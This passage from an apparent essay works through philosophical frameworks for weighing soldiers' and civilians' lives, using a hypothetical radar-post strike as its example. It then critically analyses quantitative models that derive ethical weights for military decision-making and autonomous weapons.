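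- The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
- There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

Course B seems to meet the first three conditions. The post is a military objective, the commander wants only to destroy it, and the strike would work just as well if the house next door were empty. Bombing the crew's families fails the third condition, because the plan works by harming them.

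The fourth condition brings back the original problem. It requires that destroying the post be a good enough reason to kill eight civilians, but the doctrine gives no way to judge whether it is. Critics therefore say that the verdict depends entirely on whatever principle settles the fourth condition. Some versions of the doctrine also include Walzer's demand that attackers accept extra risk to reduce the harm they foresee, which counts in favour of A.

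It can also be hard to say what a person intends. A commander who bombs the crew's families might claim to want the crew only to believe that their families are dead, and to regret that the bombs actually kill them. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the deaths seem too close to the commander's means to count as a side effect. Dumitrescu's *Double Effect, Pacifism and Intentions* (2019) raises doubts even about bombing a munitions factory, which Elizabeth Anscombe's use of the doctrine appears to allow.

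Warren Quinn tried to avoid the problem by asking whether a plan deliberately involves the victims to gain something from their involvement. Bombing the families does, whatever the commander hopes will happen to them, but the air strike does not, because the eight people in the house contribute nothing to its success. Quinn held that harm of the first kind can be justified but needs a larger benefit, so his version also requires some weighing.

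The philosopher T. M. Scanlon denies that intentions affect permissibility in this way. Suppose two pilots could fly the same justified strike on the radar post, and one of them secretly hopes that the deaths will terrify the town. It would be odd to say that this pilot must turn back and leave the post working. Scanlon thinks the bad intention reveals a fault in the pilot's reasoning but does not make the strike wrong. A defender of double effect can reply that intentions guide what people do next. If the bomb destroys the post and the house turns out to be empty, only the pilot who hoped for the deaths has a reason to look for another house.

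### Constraints in a catastrophe

An absolute constraint against killing innocent people forbids killing one even to save a city. Many people find that impossible to accept. Some philosophers instead defend threshold deontology, the view that a constraint binds only until obeying it would lead to a great enough disaster.

Walzer's version, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), takes the name "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill. It allows a state to deliberately attack civilians only if the state faces an imminent danger of the most terrible kind, such as the enslavement or extermination of a people, and has no other way to avert it. Walzer thought that Britain's bombing of German cities might have met this test early in the Second World War, when Britain stood alone against Nazi Germany and had few other means of attack. But the bombing continued long after that, and Germany was already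 losing when the Allies destroyed Dresden in February 1945. Walzer held that even in a true emergency, leaders who order such killings are guilty of a wrong, although they had to commit it.

Rocket fire at one town is terrible for the people who live there, but it falls far short of this standard. So the commander could not appeal to supreme emergency to justify bombing the crew's families.

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary. If it is set at 10,000 lives, a leader may not kill an innocent person to save 9,999 people but may do so to save 10,000. Defenders can answer that the boundary is vague, like that of a heap, but that there are still clear cases on either side. This reply does little to prevent misuse, because the leaders who declare an emergency are the ones who want to use the exception, and states at war easily persuade themselves that their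 survival is at stake. Additional Protocol I contains no such exception to its ban on attacking civilians.

### Justifying the plan to each person

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any set of principles that permitted it. We apply this test by comparing individuals' objections without adding them together. Scanlon imagines Jones, a technician trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Millions of viewers would each lose a few minutes of football, but none has an objection as serious as Jones's, so the station should stop the broadcast.

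Each of the 120 soldiers in the ground assault has a 1 in 20 chance of dying, while the eight people in the house are almost certain to die in the air strike. The assault would also kill one civilian, whose objection is as strong as that of anyone in the house. Scanlon allows numbers to break ties between equally serious objections. The civilian's objection balances that of one person in the house, which leaves seven people whose objections are stronger than any soldier's. The assault is therefore easier to justify than the air strike, and reaching this conclusion doesn't require assigning a value to a life.

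The comparison is much closer if it is based on results instead of risks. Six soldiers will die, and each loses as much as any civilian does. A soldier could reasonably ask why a death should matter less because nobody knew in advance whose it would be. Matching deaths one for one leaves A ahead by a single life.

Considering only risks also leads to trouble with course C. Suppose that the rockets threaten a city of 300,000 people and will kill 300 of them unless the force destroys the post. Each resident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, and so has a much weaker objection than someone facing almost certain death. The commander would have to hold back and let 300 people die to avoid killing eight. Some philosophers accept this result, but most people would think it too bad to justify refusing to add up the residents' objections.

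### Judgment and commitment

Aristotle thought that no set of rules could replace practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and act well. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, apply this idea to military command. People acquire practical wisdom through practice, and nobody can list in advance everything that may matter to a decision. A wise commander might reject tonight's ground assault because the platoon has not slept for two days. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach US Army officers, fear that commanders who keep deferring to a computer's recommendations will lose this ability. They also think that a commander who routinely ignores useful tools may lack prudence.

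Commanders need such judgment to apply any rule, but it helps less when wise people disagree. Ringquist and Thompson quote Aristotle's remark that "We deliberate not about ends but about means." The choice between A and B is partly about ends, because it depends on how much soldiers' safety should count against civilians'. Practice can also teach bad habits. An army that approves careless strikes every day trains its officers to think them normal, and an outsider who wants to correct those officers needs reasons that can be put into words.

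Chang holds that when options are on a par, a person can commit to one of them, which gives them a new reason to stay with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang calls such reasons "will-based", in contrast to the "given" reasons that come from the facts.

Chang's account works better for careers than for air strikes, because people choosing a career are mainly deciding about their own lives, while a commander is deciding which other people will die. The eight civilians could fairly ask why an officer's act of will should count as a reason to kill them. Chang can reply that commitment only selects among options that are already on a par, so it cannot make a wrong plan permissible. But then the commander needs some other test for which plans are permissible. Commitment makes more sense for a whole army, which could publicly commit to accepting more risk to spare civilians.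 Its soldiers would know what to expect, and commanders in different districts would treat similar cases alike.

### Verdicts from a range of weights

One such test uses numbers without requiring everyone to agree on them. A civilian death counts as 1, a soldier's death as *s*, and the failure of the mission, including the harm the rockets would go on doing, as *m*. The losses are then 6*s* + 1 for A, 8 for B, *m* for C and 12 for D.

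The staff only has to set limits for *s* and *m*, not exact values. Suppose it agrees that *s*, the weight of a soldier's death relative to a civilian's, lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and that *m* lies between 5 and 20. A plan is permissible if it is best under at least one weighting within these limits, and wrong if some other plan beats it under every such weighting. The test for permissibility comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. *Optimization and Beyond* (Jitendranath, 2024) compares his work with other rules for hard choices.

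Three weightings are enough to show that A, B and C are all permissible.

| *s* | *m* | A | B | C | D | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 12 | A |
| 1.5 | 20 | 10 | 8 | 20 | 12 | B |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 12 | C |

D is wrong, because its loss is always 12 and B's is always 8.

New information can change these verdicts. If the staff learns that the next rockets will probably hit a crowded shelter, it might put *m* between 15 and 20. B then beats C under every weighting, so C is wrong, while A and B remain permissible. If the enemy is about to withdraw and the rockets will do little more harm, *m* might lie between 1 and 3. The loss from holding back is then at most 3, and the loss from the assault is at least 4. Only C is permissible, so it is right in the strict sense.

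The method also reproduces the pattern in the small-improvement argument. A-plus, the assault with better smoke cover, has a loss of 5*s* + 1, which is lower than A's for every positive *s*. But when *s* is 1.5, A-plus has a loss of 8.5 and B has a loss of 8, so A-plus does not beat B under every weighting. If the smoke is available, A becomes wrong and B stays permissible. This fits Rabinowicz's account of parity in terms of permissible preferences.

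The staff has to compare the plans under one weighting at a time. A's loss ranges from 4 to 10 and A-plus's from 3.5 to 8.5. A-plus is better under every weighting, but someone who looked only at these overlapping ranges would miss this. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) shows that comparing whole ranges in this way can rule out too few options.

A commander who wants a single answer might choose the plan with the smallest worst-case loss. The worst case is 10 for A, 8 for B and 20 for C, so the commander would choose B. If the staff instead counts a soldier's death as 1 and converts the other weights to match, the same limits give a worst case of 8 for A and 16 for B. The commander would then choose A, although only the unit has changed. The verdicts "permissible" and "wrong" don't depend on the unit, because changing it never changes which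 plan is best under a given weighting.

According to London and Mohseni, Levi himself narrows the choice by applying further values to the plans that pass the first test. A commander left with A, B and C might then prefer C because nobody can undo a death, but the force can still attack tomorrow.

### Maximal and optimal choices

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues in *Reason and Justice* (2016) that a choice can be reasonable even when no option is best. He calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other is better. He imagines a man named Ashraf who can stop terrorists either from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone or from murdering a thousand people somewhere else, but not both. Even after thinking as hard as anyone could, Ashraf may be unable to rank the two losses or to judge them equally bad. Each choice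 is then maximal but neither is optimal, so he may reasonably make either.

Sen uses Buridan's ass to illustrate the danger of insisting on the best option. The ass starved between two haystacks because it could not tell which was better, though either was better than starving. Similarly, a commander who cannot decide between A and B will end up with C by default, which is worse than both if the rockets are about to hit the shelter.

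Jitendranath defines a hard choice as one with no rationally justified answer, and objects that under Sen's rule no choice is hard. In *Sophie's Choice*, neither child's death is worse than the other's, so the rule implies that the mother has a justified choice. Jitendranath finds it unbelievable that her choice is not hard. In any pair of options, at least one is not worse than the other, so Sen's rule implies that no choice between two options is hard. If adding a third option that is easy to compare with the one already chosen cannot make the choice hard, choices among more options are never hard either.

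Sen's defenders can reject this definition of a hard choice. The mother is justified in naming a child, because both will die if she refuses, yet she has no reason to name one rather than the other. Her choice can be justified and still agonising. Similarly, being permitted to order either the assault or the strike need not make a commander's decision easy.

If "better" means better under every weighting, then A, B and C are all maximal when *m* is between 5 and 20. But an option can be maximal without being best under any weighting. Suppose plan E, a small raid followed by a lighter strike, would destroy the post and kill three soldiers and five civilians. Its loss is 3*s* + 5.

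| *s* | A | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 8 | 9.5 |

E beats A only if *s* is above 4/3, and beats B only if *s* is below 1, so it is never the best plan. But no single rival beats E across the whole range, because E beats A at the top, B at the bottom, and C when *m* is high. Sen's rule allows E, but Levi's excludes it. By the definitions used here, E is neither permissible nor wrong.

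E has some appeal as a compromise. Officers at opposite ends of the range would disagree about whether A or B was best, but if *m* is high, both would rank E second.

Troffaes describes a similar case in which the uncertainty is about probabilities instead of values. A coin's chance of landing heads is known only to be between 28 and 70 per cent. One bet pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails. For every chance in that range, some other bet has a higher expected payoff, but no single bet is better across the whole range. Picking at random between two of the other bets, with chances of 20 and 80 per cent, gives an expected payoff of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

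Tossing a fair coin between A and B would also kill three soldiers and 4.5 civilians on average, which is better than E under every weighting. Many commanders would refuse to toss a coin over lives, but the same reasoning applies without one if there are two similar posts. Using E at both would kill six soldiers and ten civilians, while assaulting one and bombing the other would kill six soldiers and nine civilians. An army that adopted E as its regular compromise would therefore kill more civilians without saving any soldiers. If there is only one post and no coin, the case against E is weaker, but the commander still has to explain choosing a plan that no reasonable weighting ranks first.

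### Who sets the limits

The verdict on the air strike depends on the upper limit for *s*. B can be best only if a soldier's death counts for at least seven-sixths of a civilian's. People who hold that all lives count equally must set *s* at 1, which makes B wrong because A is then always better. Those who agree with Kasher and Yadlin would allow a higher figure where the state does not control the area. Choosing a limit of 1.5 instead of 1.1 therefore amounts to deciding that the strike is permissible.

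Other verdicts are less sensitive to the limits. D is wrong as long as civilian deaths count as a loss at all. C is wrong whenever the lower limit for *m* is above 8, so a staff that cannot decide between 10 and 15 will reach the same verdict with either. Even if nobody can say exactly where reasonable weights end, the staff can usefully tell the commander which verdicts would change if the limits changed.

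It would be better for a government to set the limits on the weights publicly and in advance than for commanders to set them for their own operations. Critics could then challenge the limits before anyone has a particular strike to defend, whereas commanders could choose limits that permit the plan they already prefer. Including every weight that experts propose would not work well either, because officers and academics disagree so widely about acceptable civilian deaths that the resulting range might permit almost anything.

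Sen gives some reason to hope that public argument can produce limited agreement. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft would probably have disagreed about the ideal society, but both could agree that slavery had to end. Similarly, people who disagree about the exact worth of a soldier's safety might agree that some weights given to it are indefensible.

Civilians who live near enemy radar posts seldom take part in such debates. To allow for this, a government could borrow from Scanlon's approach and exclude any weight whose supporters could not defend it to those civilians. This test would rule out giving foreign civilians no weight, but it probably would not settle whether the upper limit should be 1.1 or 1.5.

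### The objection from strict incomparability

People who think that soldiers' lives, civilians' lives and missions are strictly incomparable will reject this method. Every weighting in the range is a complete exchange rate, and using many of them does not make any one of them legitimate. On this view no value of *s* is reasonable, including those from 0.5 to 1.5. Some people object even if such rates exist, and London and Mohseni mention Kantian theories on which treating people as if they had a price violates their dignity.

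In an example from Elizabeth Anderson, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone can save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson says that people ordinarily ask what they owe to their mother and to their friend, rather than comparing the overall value of the two. A commander could likewise ask what an officer owes to soldiers and to civilians.

Rejecting all weights has a drawback, however. Dominance still rules out D, but it never rules out A, B or C, no matter how large or small *m* becomes. Someone who relies on dominance alone cannot say that holding back is wrong when rockets are about to hit a crowded shelter, or that attacking is wrong when the enemy will leave tomorrow. If no aircraft were available, they could not even say that the ground assault was better than a bombardment that killed 200 civilians and spared the six soldiers.

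They could still condemn the bombardment by appealing to a duty, such as one not to save soldiers by putting bystanders in far greater danger. But that duty does not specify how much danger is too much, so they would still have to decide whether eight deaths are too many to spare six soldiers.

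## Turning ethical principles into numerical weights

A staff that judges plans by a range of weights needs a way to set the limits of that range, and most software needs a single weight for each value. Researchers have tried to obtain weights from surveys of experts, simulated battles, the public, and the behaviour of existing machines. All of these can supply numbers for a program to use, but weights that match what people say about hard cases may still give no one a reason to act on them.

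### A single score for each plan

Analysts call the standard method multi-attribute utility. An attribute is anything that matters to the decision, such as the number of civilian deaths. The analyst scores a plan on each attribute from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, multiplies each score by the attribute's weight, and adds the results:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the plan's score on the first attribute and w₁ is that attribute's weight. The weights usually add up to 1.

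Suppose the staff at the radar post gives the post, soldiers' lives and civilians' lives a weight of one third each. Six dead soldiers score 0 for soldiers' lives, twelve dead civilians score 0 for civilians' lives, and no deaths score 1 for either. The totals are 0.64 for A, 0.78 for B, and 0.67 for both C and D, so B ranks highest.

Equal weights here make six soldiers' deaths as bad as twelve civilians', so a soldier counts twice as much as a civilian even though the weights look neutral. If the staff drops D and scores eight civilian deaths as 0, the same weights make a soldier count for only one and a third civilians, and B ties with C. A weight has no definite meaning until the staff has fixed the best and worst outcomes on each scale, so an officer can't usefully rate the importance of civilian lives from 0 to 1 without knowing those outcomes.

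Nelson (1991), a master's student at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, made an early attempt to apply this approach to military ethics. *A Value-Based Hierarchy of Objectives for Military Decision-Making* arranges a commander's values as a tree, with "The Good Life" at the top, divided into loyalty to the state and justice. Loyalty includes obedience and professional competence, while justice includes preserving human life and a just social order. Nelson ruled out the intentional killing of noncombatants but allowed commanders to trade unintended deaths against other values.

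Nelson drew these trades as indifference curves, which join outcomes that the decision-maker finds equally good. The slope gives the exchange rate between two values. Nelson used straight lines for simplicity, but on a bent curve the rate changes as losses mount, which a fixed weight does not allow.

Nelson tested the tree on a decision from the Second World War. On 14 October 1943, 291 American bombers set out to attack ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt in Germany. The raid cut German production by 67 per cent, but 60 bombers went missing. The Americans could attack again at once, when it would do the most damage, or wait for fighters with enough range to protect the bombers.

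Nelson assumed the bombing was accurate enough to leave civilian deaths out of the comparison. The remaining choice was between airmen's lives, counted under the principle of justice, and military effect, counted under loyalty. Nelson drew one graph on which waiting was better and another on which attacking at once was better. The Americans in fact waited.

Both graphs fit the same facts. The tree lists what the commander had to weigh, but it can't show whether the commander weighed it correctly. Nelson left the numerical function to others and recommended surveying Air Force personnel to estimate the curves. Whoever runs the survey would have to decide whom to include, because Nelson thought people expect junior soldiers to give justice less weight than their commanders do.

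### Scoring consequences

The US Army later paid for a model with actual numbers. Reed and Jones (2013), in *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making*, describe the Metric of Evil, which a team at the University of Alabama in Huntsville developed to tell commanders which of two plans was the lesser evil. It covers 27 kinds of harm, including deaths, injuries, homelessness, destroyed buildings and broken treaties. The evil of a plan is

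E = Σ (nᵢ^D × mᵢ^F × wᵢ)

where n is the amount of one kind of harm, w is its weight, and m depends on whether the attacker intends the harm or only expects it. The power F controls how much intention matters. When the power D is below 1, each further death adds less evil than the one before.

To set the weights, the team asked 35 people to compare the evil of actions in historical cases such as the Warsaw Uprising of 1944 and the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. Twenty came from the Army, and the rest were academics or religious professionals. The team then adjusted the weights until the model's output matched these judgments as closely as possible.

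In the best fit, civilian deaths received 90 per cent of the weight, captured or missing civilians 7 per cent, and captured or missing enemy soldiers 3 per cent. Everything else, including the deaths of the force's own soldiers, received no weight.

The best-fitting value of the exponent D was 0.5, a square root. If intention is the same in every plan and can be left out, the scores at the radar post are 0.9 × √1 = 0.9 for plan A, 0.9 × √8 = 2.5 for plan B, zero for plan C and 3.1 for plan D. By these scores, the ground assault is less evil than the air strike, and would still be if it killed 600 soldiers instead of six.

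The square root also makes the score depend on how deaths are divided among actions. One strike that kills eight civilians scores 2.5, but eight strikes that kill one civilian each score 7.2 in total. A staff could therefore make an operation look less evil by entering it as a single action.

Reed and Jones acknowledge that the lesser of two evils may still be wrong. They suggest finding a clear example of a permissible action and treating any less evil plan as permissible too. But their metric has no input for what an attack achieves, so if everyone agreed that killing eight civilians to destroy a radar post was permissible, the test would also permit killing two civilians to destroy a flag.

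The team had only four cases and 35 experts, which Reed and Jones consider too few for strong general conclusions. The developers did not claim the metric was suitable for practical use.

### Scoring violated principles

Some of the same researchers then tried scoring principles instead of consequences. *A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making* (Reed, Petty and colleagues, 2016) describes the resulting Relative Ethical Violation model. The researchers took candidate principles from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of duties, medical ethics, a US guide to the law of war, and Catholic teaching on just war. They gave military sources double weight and selected four principles.

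| Principle | What it requires | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian non-maleficence | Avoid harming civilians | 1.00 |
| Necessity | Act only if the action is militarily necessary and peaceful means have failed | 0.65 |
| Proportionality | Do not cause damage far in excess of what the enemy's aggression caused | 0.25 |
| Prospect of success | Do not inflict harm for a lost cause | 0.00 |

A principle against harming combatants appeared only in Ross's list and in medical ethics, so it was left out. The model therefore cannot directly count the six soldiers who die in the ground assault.

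To compare plans A and B, the model calculates

V = Σ (v_Bj − v_Aj) × w_j

where v_Aj is the extent to which plan A violates principle j, v_Bj is the same for plan B, and w_j is the principle's weight. A positive total means that B is the worse violation, so the model should recommend A. The article states the rule the other way round, recommending A when the total is negative and B when it is positive. Followed literally, that would always select the worse plan, so it is almost certainly a misprint.

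The researchers set the weights with a survey of 141 people. They counted 86 as experts, 51 for military experience or employment and 35 for a background in the humanities or related work, such as counselling or social work. Everyone read six invented scenarios based on real events, each with two plans that each violated a different principle.

| Basis of the scenario | First plan and what it violates | Second plan and what it violates |
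|---|---|---|
| US submarine campaign against Japan, 1945 | End a blockade: civilian non-maleficence | Continue it: necessity |
| Kashmir dispute | Ground assault: civilian non-maleficence | Air strike: proportionality |
| US operations in Afghanistan | Urban sweep: civilian non-maleficence | Rural patrols: prospect of success |
| Sinking of the *General Belgrano*, 1982 | Sink an escorting warship: necessity | Sink a transport: proportionality |
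| Battle of the Bulge, 1944–45 | Surrender: necessity | Counter-offensive: prospect of success |
| Seizure of the *Mayaguez*, 1975 | Military rescue: proportionality | Seize a ship and negotiate: prospect of success |

Participants said which plan was ethically preferable, or that neither was. To match the experts' judgments as closely as possible, the researchers tried 625 combinations of weights, then made small random changes to the best one. The resulting weights favour the second plan in every scenario.

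### The size of the harm

The scenario based on Kashmir shows how the calculation works. Troops from a country called Purple have occupied a village in a province controlled by Green, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Green can retake the village with a ground assault, which would cause about 700 civilian casualties and 65 among the troops, or it can bomb a base across the border. Purple has evacuated the civilians there, so the air strike would cause no civilian casualties but about 5,000 among combatants, mostly Purple's. These figures do not separate the dead from the wounded.

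With the assault as plan A and the strike as plan B, the total is (0 − 1) × 1.00 + (1 − 0) × 0.25 = −0.75. The assault is the worse violation, so the model ranks the strike higher.

The casualty figures don't enter this calculation. The total would still be −0.75 if the assault harmed seven civilians instead of 700, or if the strike harmed 50,000 soldiers instead of 5,000. The formula allows for degrees of violation, so a user could enter 0.01 for seven casualties and 1 for 700. However, the user would need a rule for converting casualties into these values, and the model does not supply one.

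Reed and Jones discuss a general form of this problem, drawn from the computer scientist Bruce McLaren. A tool has to oversimplify its inputs to deliver ethical verdicts, and otherwise it can only point out what is relevant.

Survey respondents saw the casualty figures and probably reacted to them, so the low weight on proportionality may partly reflect how they felt about 5,000 soldiers compared with 700 civilians. Different figures in the same scenario might have produced a different weight.

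Proportionality also means something different here than it does in law. A lawyer would certainly apply the legal rule to the ground assault, with its 700 civilian casualties, but the model records a proportionality violation only for the strike.

### What the survey can show

To measure agreement, Reed and colleagues subtracted the number of disagreements from the number of agreements and divided by the total. A score of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means that two groups agree as often as they disagree, and −1 means complete disagreement. All the scores were below zero, so disagreements outnumbered agreements in every comparison, even between experts.

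| Compared with the experts | Agreement score | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | −0.065 | 47% |
| Metric of Evil, refitted to this survey | −0.244 | 38% |
| Other experts | −0.252 | 37% |
| Non-experts | −0.259 | 37% |
| Random answers | −0.273 | 36% |
| Model with equal weights | −0.644 | 18% |

Experts' answers matched one another only slightly more often than they matched random answers. Other researchers have also found that experts disagree widely about how many civilian deaths a target can justify.

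In the bottom row, the weights are equal, so the two violations in each scenario cancel out and the model always returns "neither". About 18 per cent of the experts' answers must therefore have been "neither". The fitted model always selects one of the two plans and matched 47 per cent of the answers, so the remaining 35 per cent favoured the plan it did not select.

The fitted model matched the experts' choices more often than the experts matched one another's, but this doesn't mean that its choices were better. Any program that gives the majority's answer will match a divided panel more often than the panel's average member does. If 60 per cent of a large panel prefers an air strike and 40 per cent prefers an assault, a program that always answers "air strike" matches 60 per cent of the panel, while two members chosen at random agree only 52 per cent of the time.

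The survey can rank the principles but cannot measure how much more one matters than another. Each plan violates only one principle, so the model's answer depends only on which of two weights is larger. Weights of 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 would produce the same six answers.

Those distances matter when a plan violates more than one principle. Under the published weights, a plan that violates both necessity and proportionality scores 0.90, less than the 1.00 for a plan that harms civilians. With weights of 0.80 for necessity and 0.60 for proportionality, which fit the survey equally well, the first plan would score 1.40 and be the worse of the two.

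The same is true of the zero weight for prospect of success. The survey shows only that this principle came last, but with that weight a hopeless attack scores no worse than a promising one that does the same harm. Reed and colleagues leave this result for later research to explain.

They also conclude that no principle completely overrides the others, not even the one against harming civilians. The fitted weights do not establish this, because a strict ranking with civilian harm at the top would give the same six answers. The researchers tried a version that considered only civilian harm, and it matched 31 per cent of the experts' answers. But three of the six scenarios do not involve that principle, so in those it could only answer "neither".

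The experts' answers are better evidence for the conclusion. Assuming they chose "neither" about equally often in both halves of the survey, roughly 44 per cent of their answers in the three scenarios about civilian harm favoured the plan that avoided it, and 38 per cent favoured the other plan. Many experts were therefore willing to put another principle ahead of avoiding civilian harm.

Finally, the researchers tested the model on the same six scenarios they had used to fit it. Only a test on new scenarios could show whether the weights predict anything. The Metric of Evil gives reason to doubt that they do, because its weights shifted when the researchers refitted it to this survey. Civilian casualties received 51 per cent of the weight, and utilities destroyed on the friendly side received about 40 per cent, up from zero in the best earlier fit.

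### Weights from simulated battles

A computer can simulate far more battles than people can judge, so Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, propose deriving weights from the simulations. They argue that an attribute deserves more weight if it helps distinguish one situation from another. By this reasoning, if casualties remain high in every scenario, they contribute less to the decision and should count for less.

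This is partly right. If every plan for the radar post would kill eight civilians, those deaths could not help the commander choose among them. But a weighted sum already allows for this, because it takes the same amount off every plan's score. Reducing the weight as well makes no difference when the deaths are equal, and distorts the choice when they are nearly equal. If one plan would kill 100 civilians and another 103, the difference is still three lives, the same as between plans that would kill none and three. Heavy casualties under every plan may also be the best reason to carry out none of them.

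Akay and colleagues illustrate their methods with an autonomous weapon that a force might use in two kinds of operation. They draw artificial data for two attributes, force protection and proportionality, with higher scores making it more favourable to use the weapon. Scenario 1 averages 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality. Scenario 2 averages 8 and 10. Three ways of calculating the weights give these results:

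| Source of the weights | Force protection | Proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How variation is spread across the scenarios | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Gap between the simulation and an expert's estimate | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Comparison with the other attribute | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |

In the top row, for example, Scenario 1 scores 0.54 × 15 + 0.46 × 4 = 9.94. Using the weapon looks better in Scenario 1 by the first method and in Scenario 2 by the second, although both methods use the same simulated results. It looks better in Scenario 1 whenever force protection has more than 6/13 (about 0.46) of the weight.

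The second method gives more weight to the attribute for which the expert's estimates differ more from the simulation. It does not use a judgment about how much proportionality matters, although Akay and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that human judgment is important. In the simulation, Scenario 1 accounts for 20 per cent of the variance in proportionality and Scenario 2 for 80 per cent, whereas the expert estimated 10 and 90 per cent. For force protection, the expert's estimates of 70 and 30 per cent were closer to the simulated 74 and 26, so proportionality gets 93 per cent of the weight. If the expert had estimated 20 and 80 exactly, proportionality would have had no weight.

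The first and third methods also have problems. The first uses entropy, which is highest when an attribute's variance is evenly divided between the scenarios. It therefore gives the most weight to attributes whose variance is similar across scenarios, though Akay and colleagues say these should not have a high weight. When there are only two attributes, the third method weights them equally regardless of the simulation results.

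The ranking also depends on the units. Dividing every force-protection score by ten leaves the first method's weights unchanged but changes the totals to 2.65 for Scenario 1 and 5.03 for Scenario 2, reversing their order. Akay and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the decision-maker has approved the scales and that each scale's range reflects the attribute's importance. If so, someone has judged how much proportionality matters before the simulation begins.

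Akay and colleagues assume that ethical attributes can be measured acceptably, and they leave any principle that cannot be measured for the commander to assess before making the final choice. The commander would also design the measures beforehand and pick from a few options at the end. The commander's role is real but limited, because the automatic weights help determine which options remain. If the ground assault is eliminated during the simulation, the commander may never see it. They add that an autonomous system could use the same approach to decide whether to fire, with or without an expert's estimate, in which case there might be no commander to consider what the measures leave out.

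### Weights from the public

Armed forces act on behalf of the public, so a government might ask citizens for the weights. For *Autonomous military systems beyond human control*, researchers asked 1,980 Australians to design two machines, a minesweeping submarine and a drone that can drop bombs. Each feature had a price, and the budget covered only about a quarter of the options. Participants therefore had to give up some features to get others, whereas in ordinary surveys people can call everything important.

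When asked directly, a third of the participants opposed autonomous military systems. But 31 per cent of all participants bought no additional human control for the submarine, and only 28 per cent bought human-assisted decisions for the drone, fewer than the 40 per cent who bought video recordings of its bombings. Of those who bought no human control for the submarine, 23 per cent bought it for the drone. In their comments, participants often said that human control mattered less deep underwater, where a mistake would endanger few people.

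A single weight for human control would therefore misrepresent many of these people's views about at least one of the machines. Their choices also reflect the prices, since someone might value human control highly but find it too expensive. Because nobody had to choose between soldiers' and civilians' lives, the commander at the radar post can't use the results to decide between A and B.

A government that asked citizens that question would have to decide whether to let them discuss it first. *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment* describes two panels of specialists from military operations, foreign policy, non-governmental organisations and industry. Discussing values changed the panels' views of which options were acceptable. Weights collected after a discussion are more justifiable as a guide for a machine if people have learned from one another, but not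 if they have merely deferred to the most confident speaker.

### Weights inferred from behaviour

A machine may already trade one kind of harm against another at a rate its users do not know. *Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) proposes a way to work out that rate from the machine's behaviour.

Suppose a program scores vehicles near the radar post and marks those above a threshold for attack as rocket launchers. Lowering the threshold would catch more launchers, but would also mark more civilian vehicles. Bontempi assumes that the threshold is where the average loss is smallest. At that point, the harm from lowering it slightly would equal the benefit, which gives the formula

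L_FP / L_FN = (change in detection rate / change in false-alarm rate) × (P_P / P_N)

L_FP is the loss from a false alarm, here an attack on a civilian vehicle, and L_FN is the loss from missing a launcher. P_P and P_N are the proportions of launchers and civilian vehicles.

In a hypothetical set of 2,000 vehicles, 200 are launchers and 1,800 are civilian. A slightly lower threshold would catch nine more launchers and mark 18 more civilian vehicles. The detection rate would rise by 4.5 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by one, so the weight of a false alarm relative to a miss is 4.5 × 200/1,800 = 0.5. At the current threshold, the program acts as if attacking a civilian vehicle were half as bad as missing a launcher.

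Bontempi recovered such ratios for 20 simulated programs whose true ratios were known. The method suits a program with a fixed threshold better than it suits a commander, who may have no consistent exchange rate to recover. But it works only if the threshold is the best one for the designers' aims. If they set it carelessly, the method recovers a ratio nobody intended.

Bontempi also assumes that people who accept a machine's behaviour endorse its weights. In one example, a self-driving car trained in the deserts of Arizona is used in crowded Naples. Bontempi argues that an Italian driver who accepts the way it drives implicitly places a lower weight on human life than the car's designers intended. But the driver may not know how much more likely an accident is in Naples and, if so, can't have endorsed that risk.

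The method is more promising as a check on manufacturers. If a company told an army that its program treated attacking a civilian vehicle as ten times as bad as missing a launcher, a measured ratio of 0.5 would show that something was wrong, but not whether ten was the right number.

### Predicting judgments and justifying them

A weight can accurately reflect what people think and still be a bad guide to what a commander should do. Reed and Jones defend simple weighted sums by citing the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found that even formulas with random weights can outperform human judges if they include the right factors. In one of Dawes's studies, a formula used students' grades and test scores to predict how their teachers rated them, and researchers could compare the predictions with the actual ratings.

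There is no equivalent way to check whether the air strike is right. The Metric of Evil's accuracy was measured against the experts' collective judgment because its developers could find no better standard. If those experts all shared a prejudice, a model that copied it would get a perfect score.

Expert opinion is plausibly evidence about right and wrong, much as agreement among doctors is evidence about a diagnosis, when experts reach the same view independently and can explain it. A defender of these models could make this argument, but in the Alabama survey 47 per cent of the experts' answers favoured the model's choices and 35 per cent favoured the opposite. Such a narrow lead is weak evidence, and a different panel might have reversed it.

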